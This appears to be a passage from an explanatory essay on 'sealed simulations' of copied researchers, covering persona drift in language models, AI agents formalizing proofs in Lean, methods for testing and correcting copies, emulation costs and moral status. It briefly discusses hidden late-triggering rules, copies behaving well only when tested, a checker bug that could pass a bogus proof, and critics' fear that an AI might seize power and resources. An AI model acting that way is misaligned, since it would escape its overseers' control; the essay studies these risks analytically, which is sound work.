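Instructions at the start of a conversation usually define the role a chatbot plays. Persona drift is the model's gradual departure from that role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several measurements of it, including a 2024 experiment in which models drifted noticeably within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that the instructions become a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows, so they influence the model less. Some models eventually return to their default way of responding.

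If copies returned to their model's default behavior, every copy built on that model would share the same constant bias, so a larger group would not correct for it. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' first answers were already closer to the default model's answers than to those of the people they imitated.

How far a model drifts from its usual assistant character also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured this drift in three open language models by tracking a pattern of internal activity. The models drifted most often in philosophical and therapy-like conversations and were generally stable when discussing coding. This is a concern for a sealed simulation about what to value, because the researchers would spend much of their time on philosophy and might also need to comfort one another.

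Coding isn't always stable either. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 57 long coding sessions, one of which lasted 1,242 turns and included 9,643 steps by the agent. The researchers asked the model the same 25 questions at 12 points in a session. Across 23 models, the average change ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so some models drifted a good deal and others hardly at all. One study measured internal activity and the other measured written answers, which may explain why their results on coding differ. The wide range across models is encouraging because it suggests that drift depends on how developers build and train a model.

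Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that when two instances of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they nearly always turned to consciousness. Most of these conversations moved on to cosmic unity, and some ended in blank messages. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses one possible explanation, that without a human in the conversation, a model settles into whatever character its training reinforced most. It also cites an experiment in which instructions to debate made the models' personas less stable. The designers of a sealed simulation might want the simulated researchers to argue so that they catch one another's mistakes, but with current models, arguing could make them less faithful copies.

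All these measurements concern roles that a prompt assigns to a general-purpose model. A model trained from scratch on one researcher, as Wyeth proposed, would have no assistant character to revert to. It might stay in character better or drift in some other way, but nobody has built one to test this.

### Eleven days and twenty-four days

Agents that work on a task for a long time can also fail through ordinary confusion. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business, even good models had runs that collapsed. An agent might act as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and agents rarely recovered from such mistakes.

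Agents have done much better since then. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2). Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the agents formalized a simplified version of his proof by writing out every step in Lean, a language that a computer can check. According to Anthropic, they took 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and used 29,500 intermediate theorems. Humans gave only occasional, general instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

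The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform for mathematicians and AI agents. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, describes its main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The tree recorded the state of the project, so an agent with no memory of earlier work could see which statements still needed proofs and choose one.

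A shared record can keep a long project on course even when its workers forget things, and Leake's chain of one-day intervals depends on something similar. But the agents didn't recover from their collapse on their own. People outside saw that the early attempts were failing and supplied a better system, and a sealed simulation would have prevented them from doing so.

Two months later, the company Axiom Math finished a larger project. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines. People were more involved than in the Fermat project, so this is weaker evidence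 about what agents can do alone.

In both projects, Lean prevented errors from compounding. When an agent made a false step, Lean rejected the proof, so the other agents could not use it as an established result. Little more was lost than the time spent on the error. Lean lets an author leave a marked gap in a proof to fill later, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the finished proof has none. A separate program checked that the agents had proved the right statement. Even if an agent had defined some intermediate concept oddly, the final theorem would still have been true, because every step from the axioms to that statement had been checked.

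The checker itself can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug in Lean that made a bogus proof of the same theorem appear correct. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. A malicious output could exploit this kind of flaw, though the bug is no reason to doubt the agents' proof.

The Axiom project also provides some evidence about human researchers. It found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published one, about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, had to use a different argument. A hundred mathematicians, working over several decades without computer checking, left mistakes in the published proof and still reached a correct theorem. This suggests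 that errors in human mathematics are often recoverable, even when nobody notices them for years. Mathematics may be unusual here, since a true theorem usually has more than one proof.

The two projects are strong evidence that AI systems can do long and difficult work, but they provide no evidence that an imitation stays faithful. None of the agents was a copy of a particular person, and Lean would have rejected a bad proof no matter how an agent's character had changed.

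By one measure, the Fermat project was already as long as a sealed simulation. Its agents produced about six billion tokens, nearly three times the number of waking seconds in a researcher's century (2.1 billion). Evidently, a group can stay on task through billions of small choices with a reliable check on each result. But dozens of agents shared those choices, and the model's weights presumably stayed the same throughout, so no single mind spent years learning and changing.

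Runs this short also couldn't reveal a slow change in values. If a researcher's concern for other people fell by 1% a year, it would fall by less than 0.1% in 24 days, far too little for any survey or set of probe questions to detect.

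## Testing and correcting the simulated researchers

The designers can test the copies and repair faults only before they seal the simulation, so any later correction has to come from something they built in. It makes sense to start with single parts, which they can test in seconds, and work up to groups of copies that run for years.

### Functional tests

The builders of an emulation have to make many interdependent choices about detail. They can divide each neuron into thousands of electrical compartments or only a few, and store each number in 64 bits or in 8. Halving the timestep (the interval at which the computer updates the model) roughly doubles the computation. Nobody can say in advance whether more compartments or a shorter timestep would improve the copy more. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity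 as how well the copy's behaviour corresponds to the original's. They propose that builders measure it with a battery of tests, then choose the settings that give the closest match their resources allow.

The lowest-level tests compare the simulated network with recordings of real neurons. They measure how often the neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes vary, how closely groups of neurons fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can reveal faults that a short conversation might not. For example, if the timestep is too long, neurons fire in artificial synchrony, which fades as the builders shorten the timestep. The builders can also run two versions of one brain that differ only in timestep and check whether any result changes. This comparison requires no data from the original brain. For a learned imitation, the nearest equivalent is to measure log loss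 on recordings that the builders kept out of training.

Next, the builders compare the whole copy with the original. Linssen and Koene list dozens of standard psychological tests. The N-back task tests working memory by having a person watch a series of letters and respond when one matches the letter N places earlier. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how flexibly someone changes strategy when the feedback changes. Other tests cover planning, language and social understanding, and the builders can add problems from the researcher's field and questions about private memories. The copy should have the same strengths and weaknesses as the original, so a copy of a dyslexic researcher should be dyslexic.

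Because the scan destroys the brain, an emulation's original has to take the tests before the scan, and the copy may remember the questions. The builders could give the copy a second version of each test, and have the original take both versions to see how much her own results vary. An imitator's original is still alive and can answer new questions alongside the copy, but detecting small differences still takes many questions. If the original repeats her own earlier answers 80% of the time and the copy matches them 78% of the time, the builders need more than 3,000 questions before the gap exceeds the usual margin of error.

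Linssen and Koene acknowledge that there is no agreed battery of tests, and that nobody knows which tests overlap or what score is good enough. They call even a comprehensive battery "necessary, but not sufficient". Because they expect that becoming an emulation would change a person's needs and goals, they suggest giving the tests immediately after the upload. Testing this early helps separate copying errors from later changes, but it barely tests the update rules.

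### Many copies and one original

To test how copies change over time, the builders could start a hundred of them from one saved state, give them slightly different days, and ask them all the same questions every month. If their answers about honesty or concern for other people keep spreading apart, small differences in those traits are growing. If the spread levels off, something is pulling the copies back together, which the safety argument depends on.

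However, the copies can all drift in the same wrong direction while staying close together, and this shows up in their average. Suppose a researcher's concern for others naturally rises or falls by about 3% a year, and a faulty update rule also lowers it by 1% a year. In a single copy, the natural variation would hide the loss. Across a hundred copies, the average after a year would be 1% lower, with a margin of error of about 0.6%, so the builders would probably notice.

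They would then have to decide whether the change was a fault. A decent person might also become slightly less concerned about others after a year in a closed world. The obvious control is the original, but she lives her year only once, and her own concern wanders by 3%. Random wandering grows only with the square root of time, so the bias would exceed twice the wandering only when

1% × t = 2 × 3% × √t, or t = 36 years

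The builders can therefore measure the copies much more precisely than they can measure the person the copies are supposed to match.

The original researcher also becomes a worse standard over time. After five years, she has experienced family life, news and ageing, while the copies have done uninterrupted research. Even two perfect copies would disagree after such different experiences. She can't say how she would have changed in the copies' place, and she may not understand their work well enough to judge it. Her comparison is most useful in the first weeks, when a wrong update rule has done the least damage.

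A saved copy from the first day can partly replace her. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which argues that advanced AI could let institutions preserve their goals for millions of years, suggests waking several such copies and giving each a different summary of the same situation, with the arguments in different orders. If their verdicts depend on the order, the copies are responding to something other than the merits of the arguments. This is a good test for persuasive but unsound philosophy, and it doesn't require anyone to know the right conclusion. But it can't reveal a flaw the copies already had on the first day.

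After testing separate copies, the builders can run small groups for longer. They might plant a bad argument in one researcher's notes and count how many of the others accept it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed testing copies' loyalties with staged situations and direct observation of the emulation software. A sealed simulation has the advantage that the trial world can be identical to the final one, so the researchers can't tell whether anyone will act on their answer and can't behave well only during tests.

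The builders could also give invented notes from "year eighty" to a fresh copy of the researcher and see what she does. That would show how today's researcher reacts to the circumstances of year eighty, and might trigger a hidden rule that switches on at a late date. But it wouldn't show how eighty years of learning would have changed her.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that each full-length run has a probability p of failing and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, the builders need

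0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ 299

About 300 full-length runs without a failure are therefore enough. If one run fails, they need about 473 runs in total to support the same claim. If they repair the design after the failure, they have to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different design. Ten copies that work together for a century count as one run, since an error by one can spread to the rest.

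Even if all 300 runs went on in parallel at five times human speed, they would take twenty years, and the test would amount to running the sealed simulation 300 times.

One-year runs are much cheaper, but 300 of them without a failure bound only the yearly failure rate at 1%. If the rate is 1% every year, the chance of failure over a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To bring the century's risk below 1%, the builders would need about 29,800 clean one-year runs. These would take nearly as much total time as 299 century-long runs, so shorter runs save almost no computing and only let the builders do more of the work in parallel.

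Short runs also give no information about whether the risk rises with age. If the risk were 0.01% in the first year and grew by 10% a year, 300 one-year runs would have only about a 3% chance of producing even one failure. Yet half of all full-length runs would fail within about 69 years, and almost none would last a century. Slow value drift and a gradually growing imbalance between synapses would both make the risk rise with age.

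These figures assume that the judges recognise every failure. If they notice only one bad run in ten, 300 full-length runs with no observed failures bound the true failure rate at about 10% instead of 1%. A checker can easily catch a false proof, but a subtly wrong definition of value may be hard to recognise, so for that kind of answer better judges help much more than additional runs.

### Asking the original what she would have done

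The builders of an imitator can correct some of the faults that tests reveal by training it further. The best-known method is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced to address compounding error. The builders first train the imitator on recordings of the expert. Then the imitator acts, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached. The builders add her answers to the data, retrain the imitator on all of it, and repeat.

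DAgger works because the expert's recordings rarely show how to recover from mistakes she doesn't make. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game whose track floats in space. An ordinary imitator kept falling off, and more recorded laps didn't help, because the expert's laps were all much alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the imitator never fell. In a Super Mario game, the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed what to do right next to one.

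DAgger measures errors in the situations the imitator itself gets into, so it can make use of recoverability. The upper bound on loss then grows in proportion to the length of the run instead of its square. But the proof requires the number of training rounds to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the run too. That would mean billions of rounds for a century of one researcher's work, although the results from the racing game suggest that far fewer might be enough in practice.

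The method also works for language models. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used it to train small models to fix real software bugs, with a larger model as the expert. A weak student left alone often fails before it reaches any situation worth learning from, so the expert took some of the turns, with its share falling during training. The expert also supplied the right action for every turn, including those the student took. A student with 4 billion parameters then solved 27.3% of a standard set of problems, 3.9 percentage points more than with the best other training method they tried. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a variant in which the student starts each task and the expert takes over partway and finishes it.

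A living researcher can answer far fewer such questions than a model can. If she spends a minute on each and works eight hours a day for 250 days, she answers 120,000 in a year, or about one for every 17,500 decisions in a simulated century. So the builders would have to choose the questions well.

The researcher also can't reliably answer questions about later years of the simulation. The expert in the racing game doesn't change, so her answer today is right for any lap. A researcher shown a situation from year fifty can say what she would do now, but the imitator should learn what she would do after fifty years of the work that led there, and she doesn't know that. Training on her present answers would teach the imitator to stop developing, which might make it safer but would defeat the purpose of running the simulation for so long.

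### The conservative imitator

DAgger's training has to finish before the imitator works alone. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that never finishes training and asks for help whenever it is unsure. It keeps a large set of candidate models of the person it imitates and weights each by how well it has predicted her so far. It ranks the models by weight and selects each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any selected model gives. It acts with those probabilities and asks the person with the remaining probability.

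For example, suppose three serious models predict whether a researcher will publish a result or wait:

| | Publish | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% |
| Model B | 60% | 40% |
| Model C | 10% | 90% |
| Lowest | 10% | 30% |

The imitator publishes 10% of the time, waits 30% of the time, and asks the researcher the remaining 60% of the time. If her answers eventually discredit model C, the lowest probabilities become 60% for publishing and 30% for waiting, and the imitator asks only 10% of the time. The rule protects against a hostile model that predicts well for years and then predicts a terrible action. As long as the true model is among the serious ones and assigns that action almost no probability, the imitator almost never takes it.

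Cohen and colleagues proved that the questions become rarer over time and that, with a suitable α, the true model very probably stays in the serious set forever. They also proved that if the person would have been unlikely enough to cause some event, the event remains unlikely when the imitator acts in her place. The result doesn't require any situation to repeat, which makes it unusually relevant to a run that happens only once.

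But the bound on unlikely events is extremely loose over long runs. For 2.1 billion decisions, even with the most favourable constants, it is useful only for events that the person would have caused with probability below roughly one in 10^3,000,000. The proofs also assume that one of the candidate models is exactly right. In practice the method may do much better than its bounds. In a toy example, the imitator chose restaurants for a travel agent's three demanding clients, starting with about half a million models of the agent. It asked her about 487 times in 32,768 steps, roughly 4% of the occasions when a client wanted a recommendation, and no client left.

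A person is much harder to model than this travel agent. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's post about the method, Christiano imagined many wrong models that take turns disagreeing with the correct one, a single model at each decision. The exception is one unknown decision at which all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell which decision is dangerous, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions could then grow as one over the correct model's starting weight, which Christiano put below 2^(−10^14). Cohen thought this arrangement far-fetched, because most wrong models would fail early and many would fail on the same question.

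Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that lets the imitator ask less often. Let ε be the maximum total starting weight of the hostile models, and δ the minimum starting weight of the correct model. If one action leads another by more than ε, the hostile models can't be responsible for the lead, so the imitator can take the leading action without asking. The number of questions is then roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. Christiano agreed that this solved the problem for people who behave predictably, but thought that ε/δ might be 2^100 or more.

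Even the rule that asks the fewest questions needs a person to answer them, and sealing the simulation cuts off access to that person. The designers could let the imitator learn from her for years and seal the simulation once its questions were rare. But if it still needed to ask once in a million decisions, it would have about 2,100 questions in a century, the first after about 17 days on average. Each would arise because its best models of her disagreed. The imitator would have to either stop and wait, ending the run, or guess and lose the guarantee.

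The designers might instead put an emulation of the researcher inside the simulation to answer the questions. An imitator that needs less compute could then do most of the research and query the emulation only when its uncertainty is high. This seems a reasonable use for an emulation that is accurate for only a few hours, since the designers could restart it for each question. The emulation would still have to understand the situation within those hours, and any fault in it would affect its answers.

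### Restarts and notes

The remaining corrections use only what is already inside the simulation. The simplest is to restart the copies. Shulman imagined replacing each working emulation, after a short period, with a fresh copy of the same tested state, so that its values had no time to drift. A restart removes everything that has gone wrong in the copy's mind since the designers saved its state, including a steady bias from a wrong update rule. But each restart also restores any fault in the saved state, along with the original person's weaknesses.

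Restarts also erase what the copy has learned. Suppose a fresh copy needs one day of reading to catch up on each year of useful work the group has already done, and works for k days before the next restart. When the group has done w years of useful work, the copy spends w of its k days reading, so

dw/dt = 1 − w/k  and  w(t) = k(1 − e^(−t/k))

where t is in years. The table compares this cost with the drift that restarts prevent, using the earlier recursion with a = 1.001 and a constant error of 0.0001 a day:

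| Days between restarts | Useful work in a century | Largest gap in the copy's mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 29 years | 0.003 |
| 365 | 87 years | 0.04 |
| 3,650 | 99 years | 3.7 |

The reading speed is only a guess, but the pattern should hold for any field in which new work builds on old. With daily restarts, as in Leake's scheme, research stops once the notes take a day to read. Specialization would help, as would results that a copy can use without studying how others reached them. For example, the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem could rely on any statement that Lean had checked. Philosophers can rarely use each other's conclusions this way, because they usually need to understand an argument before judging whether to build on it.

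To avoid losing what a copy has learned, Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot after it has studied the subject and starting later copies from that. Later copies then don't have to repeat the reading, but they also inherit any other changes the study caused. If the designers allow a new snapshot every year, the copies running in year eighty will have accumulated eighty years of learning, and the restarts will have removed very little. *AGI and Lock-in* also concludes that copies can't act competently if they are constantly reset. It recommends frequent resets only for tasks that need little background, and having less experienced copies supervise the other tasks.

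Each copy passes its work to the next through written notes. The notes can leave out a bad mood, a private grudge or a habit the copy never mentions, and ordinary digital error correction can preserve the text indefinitely. But notes can carry false lemmas and seductive arguments, which may convince each new copy in turn. A biased copy can also pass on its bias through its choice of what to record, even if every sentence it writes is true.

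### Votes and mutual review

Majority votes work best against accidental errors. If five copies judge a question independently and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. The copies have to vote before they discuss the question, or one confident mistake may spread through the group. Voting also requires a question with a few definite answers. A hundred researchers who each write a definition of value will produce a hundred different documents, so they can't choose one by simply counting matching answers.

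Voting does not correct errors that the copies share, and on a question that misleads most of them, it makes a wrong answer more likely. If each of 101 copies independently has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong answer, the majority chooses it about 98% of the time. The philosophical questions that the researchers are supposed to settle may be of this kind, since able people have long disagreed about them.

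Mutual review can find mistakes that a vote would miss, because a reviewer examines the reasoning as well as the conclusion. It should remove many slips, gaps in proofs and reckless plans. A reviewer who has changed less than the author may also notice that the author has drifted. In *AGI and Lock-in*, such supervisors only have to stop a more experienced copy from doing anything catastrophic, not judge the value of everything it does. But in a sealed simulation, the most consequential act is writing the final answer, and the supervisor has to understand that answer to tell whether writing it would be catastrophic.

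A cautious institution could forbid any line of thought that the supervisors keep rejecting or that copies with different backgrounds can't agree about. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that this could mean halting philosophical progress altogether. Such a rule might keep values stable for a very long time, but it would defeat the purpose of the simulation, which is to make philosophical progress.

Reviewers copied from the same person share that person's blind spots. Copies of different people would share fewer, but they would still share any bias the copying method adds.

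The designers could look for errors of that kind by running separate sealed simulations, with different people copied by different methods, and comparing the answers. The simulations wouldn't need to communicate, and the designers wouldn't need to know which method was at fault. Agreement would be good evidence against errors peculiar to one method, but not against mistakes that people commonly make. If the answers conflicted on something important, the people outside would have a reason not to act on any of them.

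## What higher fidelity costs in speed, money and moral risk

Comparing several sealed simulations means paying for each of them, and detailed emulations would be slow and expensive to run. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one human emulation would need about 20,000 H100s (a type of AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022) or equivalent chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $40,000 an hour. The emulation would run at no more than about five times human speed. A century contains 876,600 hours, so for each simulated researcher

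running time = 876,600 / 5 ≈ 175,000 hours, or 20 years
cost = 175,000 × $40,000 ≈ $7 billion

A hundred researchers would cost $700 billion and occupy two million chips, about 5% of the world total that the memo forecasts for the end of 2026. Showing that a design fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 test runs without a failure, which would cost about $2 trillion even with only one researcher in each.

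The twenty years may be a bigger problem than the money, because the people who want a sealed simulation expect powerful AI soon. If they have two years left, emulations can give them ten years of thought, which is useful but far short of the centuries the proposals assume.

### Why an emulation can't run much faster

The memo starts from a model in Zanichelli and colleagues' hardware estimates that gives every neuron five electrical compartments and lets every synapse briefly strengthen or weaken with use. That model can't form new memories, so the memo adds lasting changes in synaptic strength, which roughly double the data stored for each synapse.

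The computer advances the brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Updating all 170 trillion synapses at every step would take 400,000 to a million chips, mainly because chips can't read that much data from memory fast enough. But neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second on average, so the memo assumes software that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. The number of chips then depends on the space needed to store the synapses. At reduced numerical precision they take up about 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

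3.5 petabytes / 80 gigabytes ≈ 44,000 chips

The memo gets down to about 20,000 by assuming that engineers can delete enough of the weakest synapses to shrink the data to around 2 petabytes. Nobody has validated this for a detailed brain simulation, and it loses some fidelity, since later learning might have strengthened some of the deleted synapses. Keeping every synapse would roughly double the cost, to $14 billion for the century.

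Speed is limited because the chips have to finish each step before they start the next. At N times human speed, they have 100/N microseconds per step. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for the synapses and for exchanging signals with other chips. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short to update even the neurons.

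Designers with enough money could spread the neurons over more chips. With 200,000 chips, computing the neurons would take about 1.1 microseconds per step, and twenty times human speed might be possible if the network between the chips could keep up. The century would then take five years, but it would cost about $17.5 billion per researcher. At a hundred times human speed, each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a signal takes to hop once between computers. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of 1.07 microseconds for one hop on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine.

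The same project shows that communication may be less of an obstacle than the memo supposes. Signals in a brain take time to travel, so most don't have to arrive by the next step. In Feng and colleagues' human-scale simulation, the average delay was about 76 steps. Their software sends the urgent signals first and the others while the processors calculate. Some signals still have to arrive by the next step, so no computer can get far ahead of the others.

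Better chips will help, but less than the growth in computing power suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing power has roughly tripled while the speed of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold. Nobody has yet shown a human-scale simulation with this much detail running anywhere near real time, and the Fudan group's run was far slower than real time even though it used simpler neurons.

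### Simpler and more detailed neurons

A neuron modelled as a single point needs roughly a hundredth of the computation of the five-compartment version. If point neurons were faithful enough, updating them would take about 0.1 microseconds per step instead of 11. The emulation would still need about 20,000 chips to store the synapses, but it could run faster. At twenty times human speed, the century would take five years and cost about $1.8 billion per researcher.

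Adding detail quickly makes long runs impractical. Zanichelli and colleagues note that highly detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 per neuron, each step would take about 1,100 microseconds on the same 20,000 chips, so the emulation would run at an eleventh of human speed and a subjective century would take 1,100 years. Simulations that track individual atoms usually cover less than a microsecond of biological time, and even the best machines reach only a few microseconds. The 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail.

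Copying a particular person also rules out some ways of reducing memory use. Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 computers. They took the broad pattern of connections from brain scans and drew the individual synapses at random. Because these synapses never change, their software can regenerate them from a formula each time a neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a test on less than 1% of the brain's regions, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. But no short formula generates a particular researcher's synapses, which reflect decades of her experience. The computer would also have to store every change as she learned. Feng and colleagues left out lasting plasticity because too little is known about it to model it across a whole brain.

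### The price of a language model

A learned imitation could be far cheaper than an emulation. According to the memo, the chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model at once. At $10–30 per million tokens of output, a language model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. An emulation might take several hours to write the same document. Each hour of its own time would cost $8,000 to $40,000, depending on its speed, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time.

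For a rough comparison, suppose an imitator writes one token for each of the 2.1 billion seconds the researcher is awake over a century. The output would cost $21,000 to $63,000, and a single model producing 100 tokens a second would finish in about eight months. Many copies working in parallel, as in the Fermat project, would finish sooner.

A token doesn't correspond to a second of thought, and an imitator trained on a researcher's brain data might be much larger than today's models. But even if it cost a thousand times as much, running it for the century would cost less than 1% of what the emulation would. Designers in a hurry would have a strong reason to choose imitation, although they have less reason to trust it over such a long run. Distilling an emulation into a smaller network would also save money, but the smaller network might not learn the way the researcher does.

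### Predicting the answer without running the simulation

Christiano's 2012 proposal seems to avoid the added time, expense and moral risk of higher fidelity, because the outer AI only has to reason about what the simulation would return. This may be feasible, since people can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without predicting the moves.

But the AI then acts on its own prediction. The definition might single out an emulation that is exact down to the last synapse, while the AI estimates the emulation's conclusions with whatever rough model of the person it can afford. The two kinds of error add up:

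P(AI acts on the wrong answer) ≤ P(the copy's answer differs from the original's) + P(the AI mispredicts the copy's answer)

If the AI has a 20% chance of mispredicting the answer, cutting the copy's own chance of error from 1% to 0.1% lowers the total only from 21% to 20.1%. The AI's model of the person is also much like a learned imitation, and it has to predict centuries of thought in circumstances that no recording covers.

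Critics raised this problem soon after Christiano published the proposal. One agreed that the AI didn't in principle have to run the program, but thought it might have to in practice, and might consume the universe for computing power if the calculation was large enough. Another worried that before the AI had worked out its goal, it might seize power and resources, which help with almost any goal, with no understanding of human values to restrain it. A third replied that an AI clever enough to take over for this reason could probably see that it should do so without destroying anything. This critic was more worried that, with realistic computing power, the AI would fail to do anything at all.

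Christiano hoped that the AI could rule out the worst actions without knowing the exact answer. People can be fairly sure that the simulated person would disapprove of torture, so an AI that reasons as well as people should be sure of it too. The hashed brain recordings example was a reply to this argument, since people could still be sure about torture while the AI learned nothing from the definition. Christiano answered that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The critic doubted that an early AI would have enough computing power to form a usable model of a human, and added that asking wouldn't work either, because nobody could explain to such an AI, in formal terms, what torture is.

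The doubt about computing power looks weaker today, since language models already contain a great deal of information about what people approve of. But an AI that relies on this information uses a general model of people to guess what one unusual person would conclude after centuries of work. The exact definition of that person then contributes little to the guess.

Vanessa Kosoy later identified a deeper difficulty. Predicting a very long deliberation exactly may be infeasible, and it is hard to specify what makes an approximate prediction valid without already having another way to specify the goal. Suppose the researchers would have returned a long definition of value, and the AI predicts all of it except one clause about which beings count. Almost every word is right, but whether it is a good prediction of the goal depends on how much that clause matters, which is what the researchers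 were supposed to decide.

Christiano replied that the AI wouldn't need a single approximate answer. It would keep track of its uncertainty and choose the action with the highest expected value. Suppose it gives a 70% probability to goal A and 30% to goal B:

| | Value under A | Value under B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Cautious plan | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

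An AI that acted only on its best guess would choose the bold plan, while one that allowed for its uncertainty would choose the cautious plan. Allowing for uncertainty is an improvement, and it doesn't require a measure of how close two goals are. But the result depends on the AI's probabilities. If the AI were overconfident and gave A a probability of 90%, it would still choose the bold plan. The designers could check its predictions against short simulations, but not its predictions about a century that nobody simulates.

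Prediction would be easier if the researchers reached much the same conclusion whatever happened along the way. Christiano wanted the deliberation to continue until it had probably converged, and an AI could then predict the conclusion even if it got the history wrong. If early accidents shape everything that follows, as a critic of the proposal feared, the AI would have to predict those accidents too.

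### Whether simulated researchers can suffer

The researchers might suffer even if they exist only in a definition that an outer AI reasons about, and are never run. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that an AI could create conscious beings within its own thinking and mistreat them, which they call "mind crime". An outer AI might do this if it modelled the researchers closely enough to predict them well. A coarser model would carry less moral risk but would probably make worse predictions.

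Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that "sufficiently high-fidelity human brain emulations would be conscious". This follows from the common view that experience depends on how a system processes information, whatever it is made of. They also suggest that running a program faster doesn't shorten the experience, and that running it twice produces twice as much. On this view, a researcher who spends a century in the simulation lives through a century, even if the run takes only twenty years outside. Testing her design with 300 full-length runs would create 30,000 years of experience before the real run began.

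Others deny that any program can have experiences. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer running a program understands its output no better than someone who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Some theories hold that consciousness requires living tissue. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical structure of the hardware, and arguably implies that an ordinary computer running a perfect emulation would not be conscious. If one of these views is right, the simulated researchers can't suffer, and their answer may be just as good, because a copy that behaves exactly as the original would writes the same report whether or not it feels anything.

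In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table, yet has no intelligence of its own. Human-like behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a mind unless we know what produces it, a concern that applies more to imitations than to emulations. A learned imitation may produce a researcher's sentences without anything like her fear or boredom. But designers have most reason to trust an imitation in unfamiliar situations if it works much as she does, and such an imitation is also more likely to have experiences.

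Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, find the arguments against computer consciousness weak. They think it reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that a human emulation would be conscious and have morally significant interests. They think it unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that its interests would matter as much as an ordinary person's. Even at 1%, the 30,000 years of testing amount to an expected 300 years of morally significant life, any part of which could be miserable.

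Bradley and Saad tell the story of Emma, an emulation that a company builds by averaging thousands of volunteers' brain scans. She starts out incoherent and becomes a working mind only after millions of subjective years of adjustment. To test whether she is safe, the company makes her believe she has escaped, then erases her memory and alters her mind if she behaves badly. It deletes many copies of her and resets others to the moment when they feel most rested. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment: her creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. They argue that the usual ways of making such a mind safe would be serious wrongs if done to a person, though they don't claim that safe and ethical treatment is impossible.

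Simulated researchers would start in a better position than Emma because their originals could volunteer with full knowledge of the plan, and the copies would remember agreeing to it. Nobody would need to train them to obey. But they would be confined for the whole run, and some of the best tests of their character involve deceiving them. Restarting a researcher from a saved copy to prevent drift also ends the life of someone who may have spent years diverging from that copy.

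Several obvious remedies would make the researchers less faithful copies or cause further moral problems. Bradley and Saad point out that disabling an emulation's capacity for pain would probably impair the rest of its mind. A researcher who couldn't feel grief might also misjudge what matters to people who can. Saving every copy avoids destroying any, but leaves someone responsible for a growing number of stored minds. Giving the researchers a pleasant life helps, but it doesn't undo a wrong, and one copy's happiness can't compensate another for her suffering.

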